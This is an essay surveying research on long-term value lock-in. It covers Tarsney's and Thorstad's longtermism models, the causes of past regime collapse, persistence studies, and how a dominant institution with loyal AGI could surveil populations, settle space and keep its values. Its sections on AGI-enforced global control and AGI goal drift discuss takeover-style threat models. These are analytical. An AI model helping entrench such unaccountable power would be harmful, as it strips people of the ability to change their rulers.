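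Tomasik expects values to drift so much before any lock-in that the ones eventually preserved may be almost completely alien to present-day humans. He imagines a scientifically minded mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and predicts that the trend will continue indefinitely. He thinks the recent growth of human compassion may prove just as temporary. He also argues that it would be surprising if, of all the forms of life in Earth's history, 21st-century humans were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years.

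That is a reason to start with a low estimate, but specific evidence could raise it. If people alive now are about to build the first machines that can hold values fixed, they differ from the mammal in a relevant way. But Tomasik points out that a computer's goals are much easier to edit than a human's, so AGI might speed up drift unless someone works hard to prevent it. In the two-stage model, AGI could then raise both a and d, and present influence would be no more likely to survive until lock-in than before.

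### Tarsney's race between growth and reversal

Tarsney's model has no lock-in event, but it shows how much depends on the rate of reversal. He compares two uses of a million dollars. Spending it on public health in poor countries yields the equivalent of about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit of value. Spending it on research into pandemic risks, for example, slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now, which he defines as the start of the far future.

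From then on, what he calls exogenous nullifying events occur at a constant yearly rate r. A negative event destroys the civilisation the money helped to save. A positive event creates a new one where humanity had died out, perhaps because another species evolved intelligence or aliens arrived. After the first event of either kind, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years.

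Tarsney deliberately uses a low estimate of how much a million dollars can improve humanity's chance of survival. He supposes that if humanity devoted all its labour to survival for a thousand years, it could raise that chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he estimates that it would raise the chance by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

In the first case, which he calls the steady state, civilisation stays in the solar system and produces a constant value v each year for up to 500 million years. Unless r is extremely small, the expected value of the spending is close to p × v / r. In the second case, civilisation spreads outwards at a tenth of the speed of light and supports an average of 300 million people per star. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, t³, which adds up to 6/r⁴ when discounted at rate r. So where this growth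 holds, making reversals ten times rarer makes the spending 10,000 times more valuable. The gain is smaller for some values of r because stars are much sparser outside the Milky Way.

The table gives Tarsney's results, with the public health programme worth 1.

| Nullifying events per year | Civilisation stays in the solar system | Civilisation spreads to other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
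| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If civilisation spreads, the longtermist spending does more good as long as r is below about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. If it stays in the solar system, r has to be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney considers the first threshold plausible but uncertain and the second extremely demanding, though the second depends heavily on his low estimates. If a million dollars could instead cut the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually produced a hundred times today's value, r would only need to be below 0.006.

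Accounting for uncertainty then shifts the calculation in favour of the far future. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to assign a probability below one in a thousand to expansion into space, or to r being one in a million or lower if expansion happens. With both probabilities at one in a thousand, the longtermist option is worth at least 47 times as much as the public health programme. Adding small probabilities of much faster travel and vastly larger populations raises that minimum to about 160 billion times.

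He concludes that the case for longtermism holds for someone who maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. On some reasonable views, most of longtermism's advantage rests on assumptions whose joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and he thinks it fair to worry about a decision that depends on such odds. He also suggests that longtermists may need to think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions. At a rate of one nullifying event per 100,000 years, 99 percent of the expected value comes within about the first million years.

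His result is less encouraging for people who want to reform institutions or values. Tarsney expects such changes to be easier to undo than extinction, or easier for others to achieve later, so their r may be much higher. Where value falls with the fourth power of r, a reform that is ten times as likely to come undone is worth one ten-thousandth as much as an equally important and achievable reduction in extinction risk. A lock-in event could remove this difference by making either the reform or what it replaced about as hard to reverse as extinction, but the reform would first have to survive until the event.

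Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry criticise the model for a related reason. It only accounts for effects fading after the first thousand years, and they doubt that a committed sceptic would accept that an effect lasts that long. Formally, Tarsney can reply that p measures the change in probability at the thousand-year mark, so it already includes any earlier fading. But he estimates p by dividing up the labour of all humanity, without modelling how effects fade. This shortcut may be reasonable for extinction, since humanity has to survive this century to survive the millennium, but it is much less reasonable for a new law or a moral campaign. If such efforts had a 1 in 50 chance of losing their effect each year, only about two in a billion would still have an effect after a thousand years.

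### Thorstad's case for a narrow scope

Tarsney asks whether one promising longtermist project can beat a good conventional one, while Thorstad asks how often anyone faces such a choice. He considers decisions in which the best option is also nearly the best for the far future and has expected long-term benefits larger than the short-term effects of any option. He thinks such decisions are rare, for three reasons.

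The first is rapid diminution, which means that the probability of an effect falls quickly as its size grows. Thorstad gives the example of an action whose long-term effects are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance that it does more good than saving fifty lives is less than one in a million, and even larger effects are so unlikely that they add almost nothing to the expected value.

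The second reason is that possible benefits and harms may largely cancel. Thorstad thinks that when we have little evidence about an action's distant effects, we should start by treating good and bad effects as roughly equally likely, and a noisy forecast should change our estimate only a little. In a model he adapts from economics, a forecast gets a weight of 1/(1 + N/U), where N is the variance of the forecasting error and U is the variance of our initial uncertainty. If N is 99 times U, a forecast that an action will save a million lives should raise our estimate by only 10,000 lives. To show how good intentions can backfire, he cites the effective altruists who put at least $30 million into OpenAI hoping to make the industry more cautious. Some later worried that they had helped fund a company that might build dangerous systems.

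The third reason is that people choose only among options they know about. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness, each on exactly the right day, might greatly improve the course of history, but no donor could identify those children. A donor choosing among half a dozen real charities is unlikely to find an option with anything like that effect, even if some physically possible use of the money would have one.

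Thorstad accepts the American asteroid search as an exception. It cost about $70 million and found roughly 95 percent of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide. It may avoid all three problems because extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict orbits a century ahead, and Congress already knew of a workable programme. In other cases, he argues, longtermists have to show that the three problems are absent or that the far future still dominates despite them.

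The possibility of lock-in answers the first problem well. If an action has a small chance of influencing a lock-in event, its long-term effects will most likely be near zero, because the influence usually disappears first, but there is a small chance that they will be very large, so they do not follow a normal distribution. In the two-stage example with a 100-year wait, a one-point shift in the odds is worth about 3,300 expected years of the better outcome, even though the action almost always achieves nothing. The negative findings about wartime bombing and other historical shocks do not rule out such a distribution, because those shocks happened when no known lock-in had occurred. The findings do suggest that d is high, and therefore that the wait has to be short.

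Lock-in does much less to answer the second problem. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, an online response to MacAskill's essays, agrees with him that some events will have lasting effects that could have gone otherwise, but objects that he has not shown that those effects would predictably make the future better or worse. For example, immortal rulers might keep their prejudices forever, or they might live long enough to learn from their mistakes and become wiser. In the two-stage model, the objection concerns s, which could be positive or negative. If nobody can tell which, a longer-lasting lock-in only increases how much could be gained or lost.

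MacAskill thinks people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator who never has to hear opposing arguments is less likely to make moral progress. These claims give some reason to expect that preventing a global dictatorship would improve the future, but they are little help in choosing between two draft constitutions that both protect open debate.

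On the third problem, people who expect a lock-in event have somewhere to look for options. They could ask who will write the founding rules and which drafts those people are likely to consider. They would still need to find a particular action that would change the result, and take it while the rules could still change.

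## Why past regimes and values did not last

To last a million years, a government would need a yearly chance of failure of about one in a million, and no government has come close to that. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues argue that past instability is weaker evidence than it seems that future regimes will also fail, because it had causes that could disappear. The four they list are foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours new values, and internal rebellion.

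### Foreign intervention

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and ended in military defeat. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Such defeats are weak evidence of how stable a regime was at home. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and that his own generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Caplan thinks Hitler would have ruled for life if he had attacked fewer countries.

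Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its long isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan describes a slower pressure on totalitarian states, which try to control nearly all of life and remake their subjects. News leaked into the Soviet Union and Maoist China that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and senior officials were especially likely to see this for themselves. A regime can shut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow ideas, so it falls behind until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk.

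A world government would have no neighbours, but Finnveden and colleagues claim only that one would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it. They add that one has been technologically possible for such a short time that we can learn little from its absence so far.

Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 percent if it drops to one. Part of that gap follows from the definition, since a world government can't exist alongside many independent countries. But 25 percent is still high for a kind of regime that has never lasted a century. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly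 simplified calculation.

### Ageing, death and succession

When a ruler dies, the next one may want something different. Democracies also change, though more gradually, as new generations of voters replace old ones. According to *As the Generations Churn*, an essay on communist Russia and China, most cultural change happens through this kind of generational replacement, because most people form their political outlook by about the age of 30 and adjust it only slightly afterwards.

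Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and Caplan notes that their power was very secure even while they starved millions of people to death. He thinks their systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He rejects the common view that they changed because they had proved unworkable, since conditions were comparatively good by the time reform began.

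Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some anti-Stalinists publish. Other leading communists later removed him and stopped public discussion of the party's mistakes. But as the leadership aged, reliable successors from the Stalin years became harder to find. In 1985 they chose Gorbachev, who was 54, and his moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. China changed faster. Deng Xiaoping won power within a few years of Mao's death in 1976 and went on to privatise farming in all but name.

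Finnveden and colleagues take Caplan to mean that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries, but his own account is more mixed. He calls succession the key to a totalitarian regime's longevity, but he thinks that when a leader's death made change possible, new leaders moderated their policies mostly because freer countries existed to compare with their own.

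Caplan also believes the regimes could have tried much harder. The Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling committee, could have considered only hardliners for leader in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed. This is easy to say in hindsight, and Caplan concedes that Khrushchev's turn against Stalin was perhaps unforeseeable. He also has very few cases, since he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point.

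In a simulation by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, authoritarian leaders who didn't age stayed in power only four years longer on average, on top of about twelve. For the simulation, Sandberg fitted a statistical model to databases of political leaders to estimate how age affects the risk of losing power. In the interview *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), he disagreed with Caplan, who has put the chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80 percent.

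Sandberg explained that a new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of falling. The risk drops as the dictator removes rivals, then climbs slowly, partly because of age. But relatively few dictators die of natural causes, and most fall to the people around them. If the yearly risk were constant, an average rule of 12 years would mean a risk of about 8.3 percent a year, and an average of 16 years without ageing would mean about 6.3 percent. Ageing would then account for only a quarter of the risk, and a dictator who never aged would have about a 1 in 600 chance of lasting a century.

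The estimate is hard to check because no full version seems to have been published. Sandberg said it came from a little model he had been playing around with, and Finnveden and colleagues still listed the results as forthcoming in 2023.

Even a correct average can hide the cases that matter most for lock-in. Suppose that 98 out of every 100 dictators gained nothing from not ageing, and the other two gained 200 years each. The average gain would be four years. Past data can't show directly whether such exceptions would occur, because no ruler has outlived a normal human lifespan. Caplan's claim about Stalin and Sandberg's claim about the typical dictator could therefore both be right.

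Other research suggests that regimes usually survive the death of a leader. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor's study of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 percent of cases the regime remained intact through the following year, much more often than when leaders left in other ways, such as coups. Their article, *When Dictators Die* (2016), concludes that the deaths of today's ageing autocrats will probably leave their systems in place. This doesn't contradict Caplan, because a regime can survive while its values change. The Soviet and Chinese regimes, for example, both count as having survived the deaths of Stalin and Mao.

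Nyrup finds in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders still average about 55. Nyrup examines better medicine as one possible explanation. Finnveden and colleagues think that medicine might eventually end human ageing, and that even if it didn't, a regime could hand power to AGI systems that don't age.

### New technology that favours new values

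Technology can change which groups prosper, as the invention of farming did. It can also change how ideas spread. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the printing press, which played a significant part in the spread of Protestantism. More recently, photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise resistance.

Caplan accepts that those machines weakened totalitarian rule, but he doubts that past inventions are much of a guide to future ones. He thinks better surveillance would have done little to prolong the Soviet regime, which after Stalin could keep the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater threat came from officials who had privately stopped believing in the system. He suggests that brain scans might one day expose such officials, which cameras would not have done.

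Finnveden and colleagues describe two ways this source of change could end. The first is technological maturity, when major inventions run out. The second could come much earlier, if one coalition became so dominant that no invention could let a powerless group overtake it.

The printing press is a difficult case for the second idea, because it helped opponents of the Catholic Church even though the Church dominated religion in western Europe. But the Church depended on princes who could change sides. The coalition that Finnveden and colleagues describe would have as many loyal AGI systems as it needed, so it would have far fewer potential defectors. Their argument therefore depends on solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend.

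### Internal rebellion

Finnveden and colleagues divide rebellions into two kinds. In one, people the state depends on, such as soldiers or security officers, launch a coup or let one happen. Khrushchev's removal by his colleagues was a peaceful version. In the other, rebels win even though the state's supporters keep fighting for it. If AGI systems loyal to the regime did the work of soldiers, police and officials, the regime would have no essential human supporters who could switch sides. The second kind of rebellion would be implausible if the regime were powerful enough compared with its population.

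If Sandberg is right that most dictators are brought down by the people around them, those people are the biggest of the four dangers to an individual ruler. Ending ageing would not remove that danger, and an automated army would not protect a small country from a much stronger neighbour. To last into the very long run, a regime would have to remove all four dangers. Suppose each adds one percentage point to a regime's yearly risk of falling. Removing three would cut the risk from 4 percent to 1 percent, but would raise the regime's average remaining life only from 25 years to 100.

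### Values that outlast governments

A government can fall while the values of the people it ruled survive. Economists who study historical persistence look for such cases by testing whether past differences between places predict differences between the same places today.

Voigtländer and Voth found more antisemitism in the Nazi era in German towns that had attacked their Jewish residents around the time of the Black Death, nearly 600 years earlier, than in towns that had not. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn found that men and women have less equal roles today in countries whose people traditionally farmed with the plough. Other studies link modern institutions to the death rates of European colonists, or trace differences between countries back to 1000 BC.

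*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) argues that much of this literature relies on faulty statistics. Places near each other tend to be alike, so a hundred neighbouring towns provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. Many things also vary steadily across a map, as they do from north to south in Italy, and any two that do will tend to be correlated even if neither affects the other.

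A simulation shows how misleading it can be to ignore location when testing for a link between two variables. It scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each one two numbers. The two sets of numbers were unrelated, but nearby towns had similar numbers. A common test that ignores location found a link in 38 percent of trials, when it should have found one in about 5 percent. In one trial, the test put the probability of such a strong link arising by chance at 1 in 10,000, when it was actually 1 in 10.

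They then retested one leading result from each of 30 published studies, controlling for location and allowing more strictly for the similarity of neighbours. The table gives the results for five of them. The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least that strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| Past difference studied | Places in the retest | Original p-value | p-value after correction |
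|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval pogroms | 320 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Use of the plough | 139 | under 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Deaths of European colonists | 64 | under 0.001 | 0.34 |
| Conditions in 1000 BC | 105 | 0.002 | 0.23 |
| The Inquisition | 546 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |

Only two of the 30 results, one of them on the Inquisition, stayed below 0.05, and two more, including the one on pogroms, stayed below 0.10. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly ran simpler checks on 25 studies and found that the estimated effects typically shrank by more than half.

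There are good replies to this criticism. A result that is no longer significant may still be true, and Conley and Kelly say "we just cannot tell with the data at hand" how strong history's effects are. They stress that they are not trying to disprove any particular study, and that other results in the same papers may hold up better. Their correction also raises the bar for significance in most of the studies from about 2 standard errors to 3.2, so it can miss real effects of moderate size.

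Controlling for location may also remove part of a real effect. In the plough study, location alone accounts for 74 percent of the variation in plough use, which leaves little variation to test. If ploughs did shape later values, their influence would vary by location in much the same way as plough use.

Even the strongest of these findings would not show that values stay fixed, because they concern differences between places, which can persist while every place changes. For instance, two towns could both become far less antisemitic over six centuries while one always remained somewhat more antisemitic than the other.

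### What history can and cannot rule out

Persistence studies cover centuries or, at most, a few millennia. If an effect has lasted 3,000 years, its yearly chance of disappearing was probably lower than one in a thousand, because at that rate it would have had only a 5 percent chance of surviving that long. But lasting a million years requires a rate about a thousand times lower still. Researchers also look for effects that lasted, so a few long-lived examples are weak evidence of how long effects usually last.

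The collapse of past regimes is weak evidence about how long a future one could last. Suppose one person believes that a world government run by AGI could last a million years, and another believes it would collapse within a thousand. Both should expect past empires to have fallen, since none had AGI or ruled the world, so the historical record does little to settle their disagreement.

The two views don't necessarily start out equally plausible. Million-year stability requires every serious cause of change to disappear or become extremely rare, because a single remaining cause is enough for collapse. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that their list of four causes is complete, and history is a poor guide to rare dangers. A cause that strikes on average once in 100,000 years has only about a 5 percent chance of appearing in 5,000 years of recorded history, but it would almost certainly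 strike within a million years.

No government has lasted even 10,000 years, so anyone who thinks a future regime could last a million has to show in detail how it would keep its power and its values.

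## How a singleton could settle space and stay in control

The most detailed account of how a government could last a million years begins with a singleton, a world order in which one agency is supreme.

### Kinds of singleton

Bostrom's examples of singletons include democracies, dictatorships and machines, as well as some arrangements that involve no government. If all advanced cultures came to hold basically the same values, those values and everyone who held them would together count as a single agency.

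A self-enforcing moral code could also create a singleton. Suppose the code requires its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of the whole world, the world becomes a singleton without anyone taking charge.

A singleton can contain many independent groups with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might do nothing but guarantee security, so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it. Bostrom groups such different things together because they could all solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers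 to nation states and international bodies. But a trend towards fewer and larger units could stop at two or three.

A singleton doesn't need fixed values. In a world republic, each generation of voters could choose new goals while the republic remained supreme. Bostrom says that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if its security technology could suppress every internal challenge, but this concerns its hold on power, not how it uses that power.

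Global value lock-in could therefore come long after the singleton forms. The citizens of a world republic formed in 2100 might argue about its principles for five centuries before adopting a permanent constitution, and people could influence its values throughout that time.

They would have to do so without the outside pressure that helped change past regimes. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within its borders to make up for this.

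### From dominance on Earth to the first launch

*AGI and Lock-in* uses a narrower concept, the dominant institution. Such an institution has uncontested military and economic power, can produce as many loyal AGI systems as it needs, and tries to keep its coercive power for as long as possible. A self-enforcing moral code could be a singleton but not a dominant institution, because it has no military power.

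Finnveden and colleagues start from this position of dominance. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes one way to reach it. If AI research speeds up its own progress, a country with a small lead could soon be far ahead of all the others.

The institution then has to keep rivals from emerging. Since AGI systems do all the work it depends on, its opponents can't hurt it by going on strike. They have to take some harmful action, which the institution can watch for. In the most extreme form of surveillance, one AGI watches each person. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold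 and 300-fold per decade. A hundredfold fall would cut the cost to $7 trillion a year, and AGI would probably also make the world much richer.

They expect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution mainly has to stop other groups from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power, or leaving for space without permission. It could do this and still let people change its policies by voting.

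Their main doubt is about cybersecurity. A hack might cause worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a decentralised one. This seems a serious problem for an institution that relies on huge numbers of similar AGI systems, because they may all share the same flaw.

Controlling who leaves matters because a group that escaped could build up its own civilisation until it became a threat. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson points out that a single lasting failure could undo every success. If a government has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each of 1,000 escape attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. Hanson thinks a strong world government may therefore be tempted to ban interstellar settlement beyond some manageable limit.

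Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, suggest the opposite policy. They argue that the best way to prevent escape is to get everywhere first, with "police probes" that stay in place even if the government has no other use for the territory. They add that a breach of a ban would be hard to undo, because the universe is expanding and a group that left fast enough for a distant galaxy could get so far ahead that nobody would ever catch it.

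Controlling the Earth might not be enough to stay in control, even before anyone travels to other stars. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone describes separate contests for the Earth, the Solar System and the galaxy. The contest for the Solar System is over the Sun's energy, which someone could capture with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors would power mining for the material to build more collectors, so an early start would be very valuable. In Stone's model, the collecting area grows about 80-fold in the first four years. A rival that noticed a $500 million project after four years would need to spend $40 billion to catch up.

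One reader replied that no group would get such a head start, because everyone with the technology would already be racing to expand. That wouldn't be true if a dominant institution had banned the race. A secret project would then be more dangerous, and the institution would have to watch asteroid mines as closely as weapons factories.

### Settlement by probe

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out what it would take for humanity to send self-copying machines to every reachable galaxy. They wanted to show that the absence of visible aliens is even more puzzling than it seems.

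Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and uses local materials to build copies of itself and anything else it needs. The replicator is assumed to weigh 30 grams. For comparison, an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. The AI and its blueprints would weigh only a few grams, since DNA can store almost 10²¹ bits per gram. A singleton could therefore include a constitution and a detailed record of its founders' views while adding almost no weight.

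The energy comes from a Dyson swarm made out of the planet Mercury. Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface, which provide the power to mine material and launch it into orbit. Turning the material into collectors takes five years, and the new collectors beam power back to the mines. Growth is exponential, so the whole planet is dismantled in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

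Launchers fixed in space, such as electromagnetic guns, then fire the probes, which need rockets only to slow down when they arrive. The table shows how long the swarm would take to collect enough energy to send probes to every galaxy within reach. The launch masses are for the 30-gram replicator.

| How the probe slows down | Launch mass | Speed compared with light | Galaxies within reach | Energy collection, 30-gram replicator | Energy collection, 500-tonne replicator |
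|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probes in the last row rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only for the most distant galaxies. The journeys would take far longer than the launches. At half the speed of light, a probe needs about 200,000 years to cross the Milky Way and billions of years to reach the most distant targets. The same method could settle the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect two or three generations of replicators to reach nearly all of them.

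These figures are estimates of what known physics seems to allow, and they depend on technology that doesn't exist. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature, and to automate any task. The replicator's tiny size isn't crucial, because even the 500-tonne version, which comes from a cautious 1980 design, would need only centuries or millennia of energy collection, which is short compared with the journey.

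They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. At 99 percent of the speed of light, hitting a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so they calculate that about 31 probes must leave for each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive. That number grows exponentially with the density of dust, and ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. Dust is a bigger obstacle to reaching other galaxies at such speeds than to settling this one slowly.

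Stone has reworked the calculation and thinks it leaves out refining materials and building infrastructure. But Stone thinks AGI could build collectors in much less than five years, and that asteroids are a more likely source of material than Mercury. Stone therefore estimates that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years, and describes this as a subjective opinion.

If any of these estimates is roughly right, a singleton could begin settling the galaxy within decades of deciding to. It wouldn't have to control Earth for thousands of years first, but it would have little time to decide what the probes should carry.

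### Governing across light-years

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so sending a message from one side to the other and getting a reply would take about 200,000 years. Even a colony 25 light-years from the capital would wait 50 years for an answer, so the capital could not run a galaxy-wide empire by giving orders.

Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* argues that citizens of a government in this position might as well have no government, because it would be like a police force that arrives three weeks after a robbery. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) discusses an article by Phil Torres, who expects catastrophic wars in space for similar reasons and wants to delay settlement for as long as possible. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that such arguments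 could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford responds to Daniel Deudney's similar warnings of interplanetary war and totalitarian rule by proposing a federation, in which planets govern themselves under shared institutions. The centre would have to give fewer orders, but somebody would still have to act when a member broke the rules. Enforcement seems feasible within the Solar System, where messages take minutes or hours, but much harder between stars.

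Finnveden and colleagues instead propose replacing command with shared values. If every expedition carries exactly the same values, each colony can work out for itself what the founders would have wanted. Two colonies may still develop different methods and disagree when they meet, so before they leave, the founders could give both the same procedure for settling disputes. If two colonies claimed the same star, for instance, the procedure might award it to whichever arrived first, and the loser would accept the result because it shared the winner's goals. MacAskill adds that the probes could build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. These would be old when they came, but they could still correct some mistakes.

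This would change the singleton from a government that gives orders into a group of colonies with shared values, which Bostrom would count as a single agency only while they continued to share values. A world republic on Earth could change its values and remain a singleton, but a galactic republic would split if only some of its colonies changed theirs. Anyone who wanted a singleton to cover the galaxy would therefore have a strong reason to fix its values, or at least its procedure for revising them, before the first launch. In this scenario, value lock-in would probably come soon after the singleton formed, even though the two are separate events.

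The colonies could still diverge, because each would face different problems for millions of years and the founders' values might not clearly determine how to handle them. For complex goals, Finnveden and colleagues would prefer a central authority to interpret the goals for everyone, because AI systems that interpreted them separately might acquire slightly different values and come into conflict. But they recommend this only as far as the speed of communication allows. Colonies thousands of light-years apart would each need their own interpreter, and other colonies could not correct that interpreter's mistakes for thousands of years.

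Armstrong and Sandberg argue that colonies' values would be less likely to change if probes flew straight to distant targets. There might then be only two steps between the original civilisation and its furthest colony, whereas Hanson had imagined settlers making short hops from star to star, with many generations of colonies in which values could change. If each founding had a 1 percent chance of altering the colony's values, the original values would have a 98 percent chance of surviving two steps, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

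This helps much less once we consider all the colonies together. If 2 percent of 250 billion star systems went astray, that would be five billion systems. For the expected number to be below one, each colony's chance of going astray over the whole period would have to be below 1 in 250 billion. Digital error correction might make copying mistakes that rare, but it can't stop a colony from reaching a different conclusion after a million years of its own experience. A few stray colonies might not matter if their loyal neighbours could contain them, which depends on how easy it is to attack a settled star.

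A singleton could also avoid most of these difficulties by staying small. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Earth could settle a few neighbouring stars and keep in touch with a delay of a few years. But this would leave the rest of the galaxy open to anyone who escaped.

### Surviving disasters

Spreading out makes an institution harder to govern but also harder to destroy. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, consider something with a fixed chance μ of perishing in each period. If there are N copies in places that face independent risks, and the survivors quickly replace any that are lost, the chance of losing them all in one period is μᴺ. With ten sites that each face a 1 percent risk per year, the chance of losing them all in a given year is one in 10²⁰.

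Any fixed number of copies will fail eventually, but Sandberg and Armstrong prove that the number has to grow only with the logarithm of time to give a real chance of lasting forever. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. An institution could start with two copies and add another after 10 years, 100 years, 1,000 years and so on. It would have eight copies after a million years and eleven after a billion, and its chance of ever losing them all would be about one in a thousand.

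The calculation fails for disasters that strike every copy at once, because extra copies don't protect against them. Sandberg and Armstrong call these common-mode risks and expect them to dominate in practice.

Some natural disasters could destroy an institution confined to the Earth. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation this century. If the risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years, and almost no chance of avoiding one for ten million.

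A civilisation run by AGI should be much better at surviving natural disasters. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years, which kills plants and the animals that eat them. Machines could get through those years on nuclear power or stored energy, and they don't catch biological diseases. An asteroid big enough to melt the Earth's surface would still destroy them, but such impacts are far rarer, and future technology could probably deflect the asteroid. If all this cut the risk a hundredfold, the chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years would be about 99 percent.

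The Sun limits how long a civilisation can survive if it stays on Earth and doesn't learn to re-engineer its surroundings. Plants, animals and other complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years, and the Sun will probably engulf the planet in seven or eight billion. Moving to a few other stars would avoid this, and settling stars far enough apart would also protect against nearby stellar explosions.

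However, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that spreading further could make a civilisation less safe. A single colony could set off one of the few dangers that might destroy a whole galaxy. One is a self-replicating weapon. The most destructive is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter. The author guesses that there is a 50 percent chance that vacuum decay is possible.

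These dangers grow with the number of independent colonies. If each of 100 million star systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of starting a galactic catastrophe, there would be one about every 10,000 years. The post concludes that an extremely effective system of government must be in place before anyone leaves for the stars. If galactic weapons are possible, this is a strong argument for forming a singleton first. But the singleton would have to stay loyal to its purpose in every one of those systems, which the distances between them would make difficult.

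### Millions of years or trillions

Finnveden and colleagues' confidence that such stability is feasible, as opposed to whether anyone will create it, depends on how long it must last. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, though they give no figure. Stability of that kind would be compatible with complete stagnation. An institution on one planet also needs no interstellar travel and can communicate almost instantly.

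Lasting billions or trillions of years is harder. The institution would need to reach other stars, and it might meet alien civilisations, which Finnveden and colleagues consider the most likely cause of failure. The models they cite suggest that such a meeting is probably billions of years away, so it hardly affects the claim that an institution could last for millions. Physical predictions are also less certain over such spans, because the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for only a few centuries.

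Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are more confident that we should give this a probability of at least 20 percent.

They are confident that a singleton could preserve information and defend itself against rivals and disasters. They are less certain that people can build AGI systems with the intended goals, or that the systems would keep those goals as they learned. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. A singleton that had defeated its rivals and spread its copies to other stars could still lose its original values if the goals of its AGI systems gradually changed.

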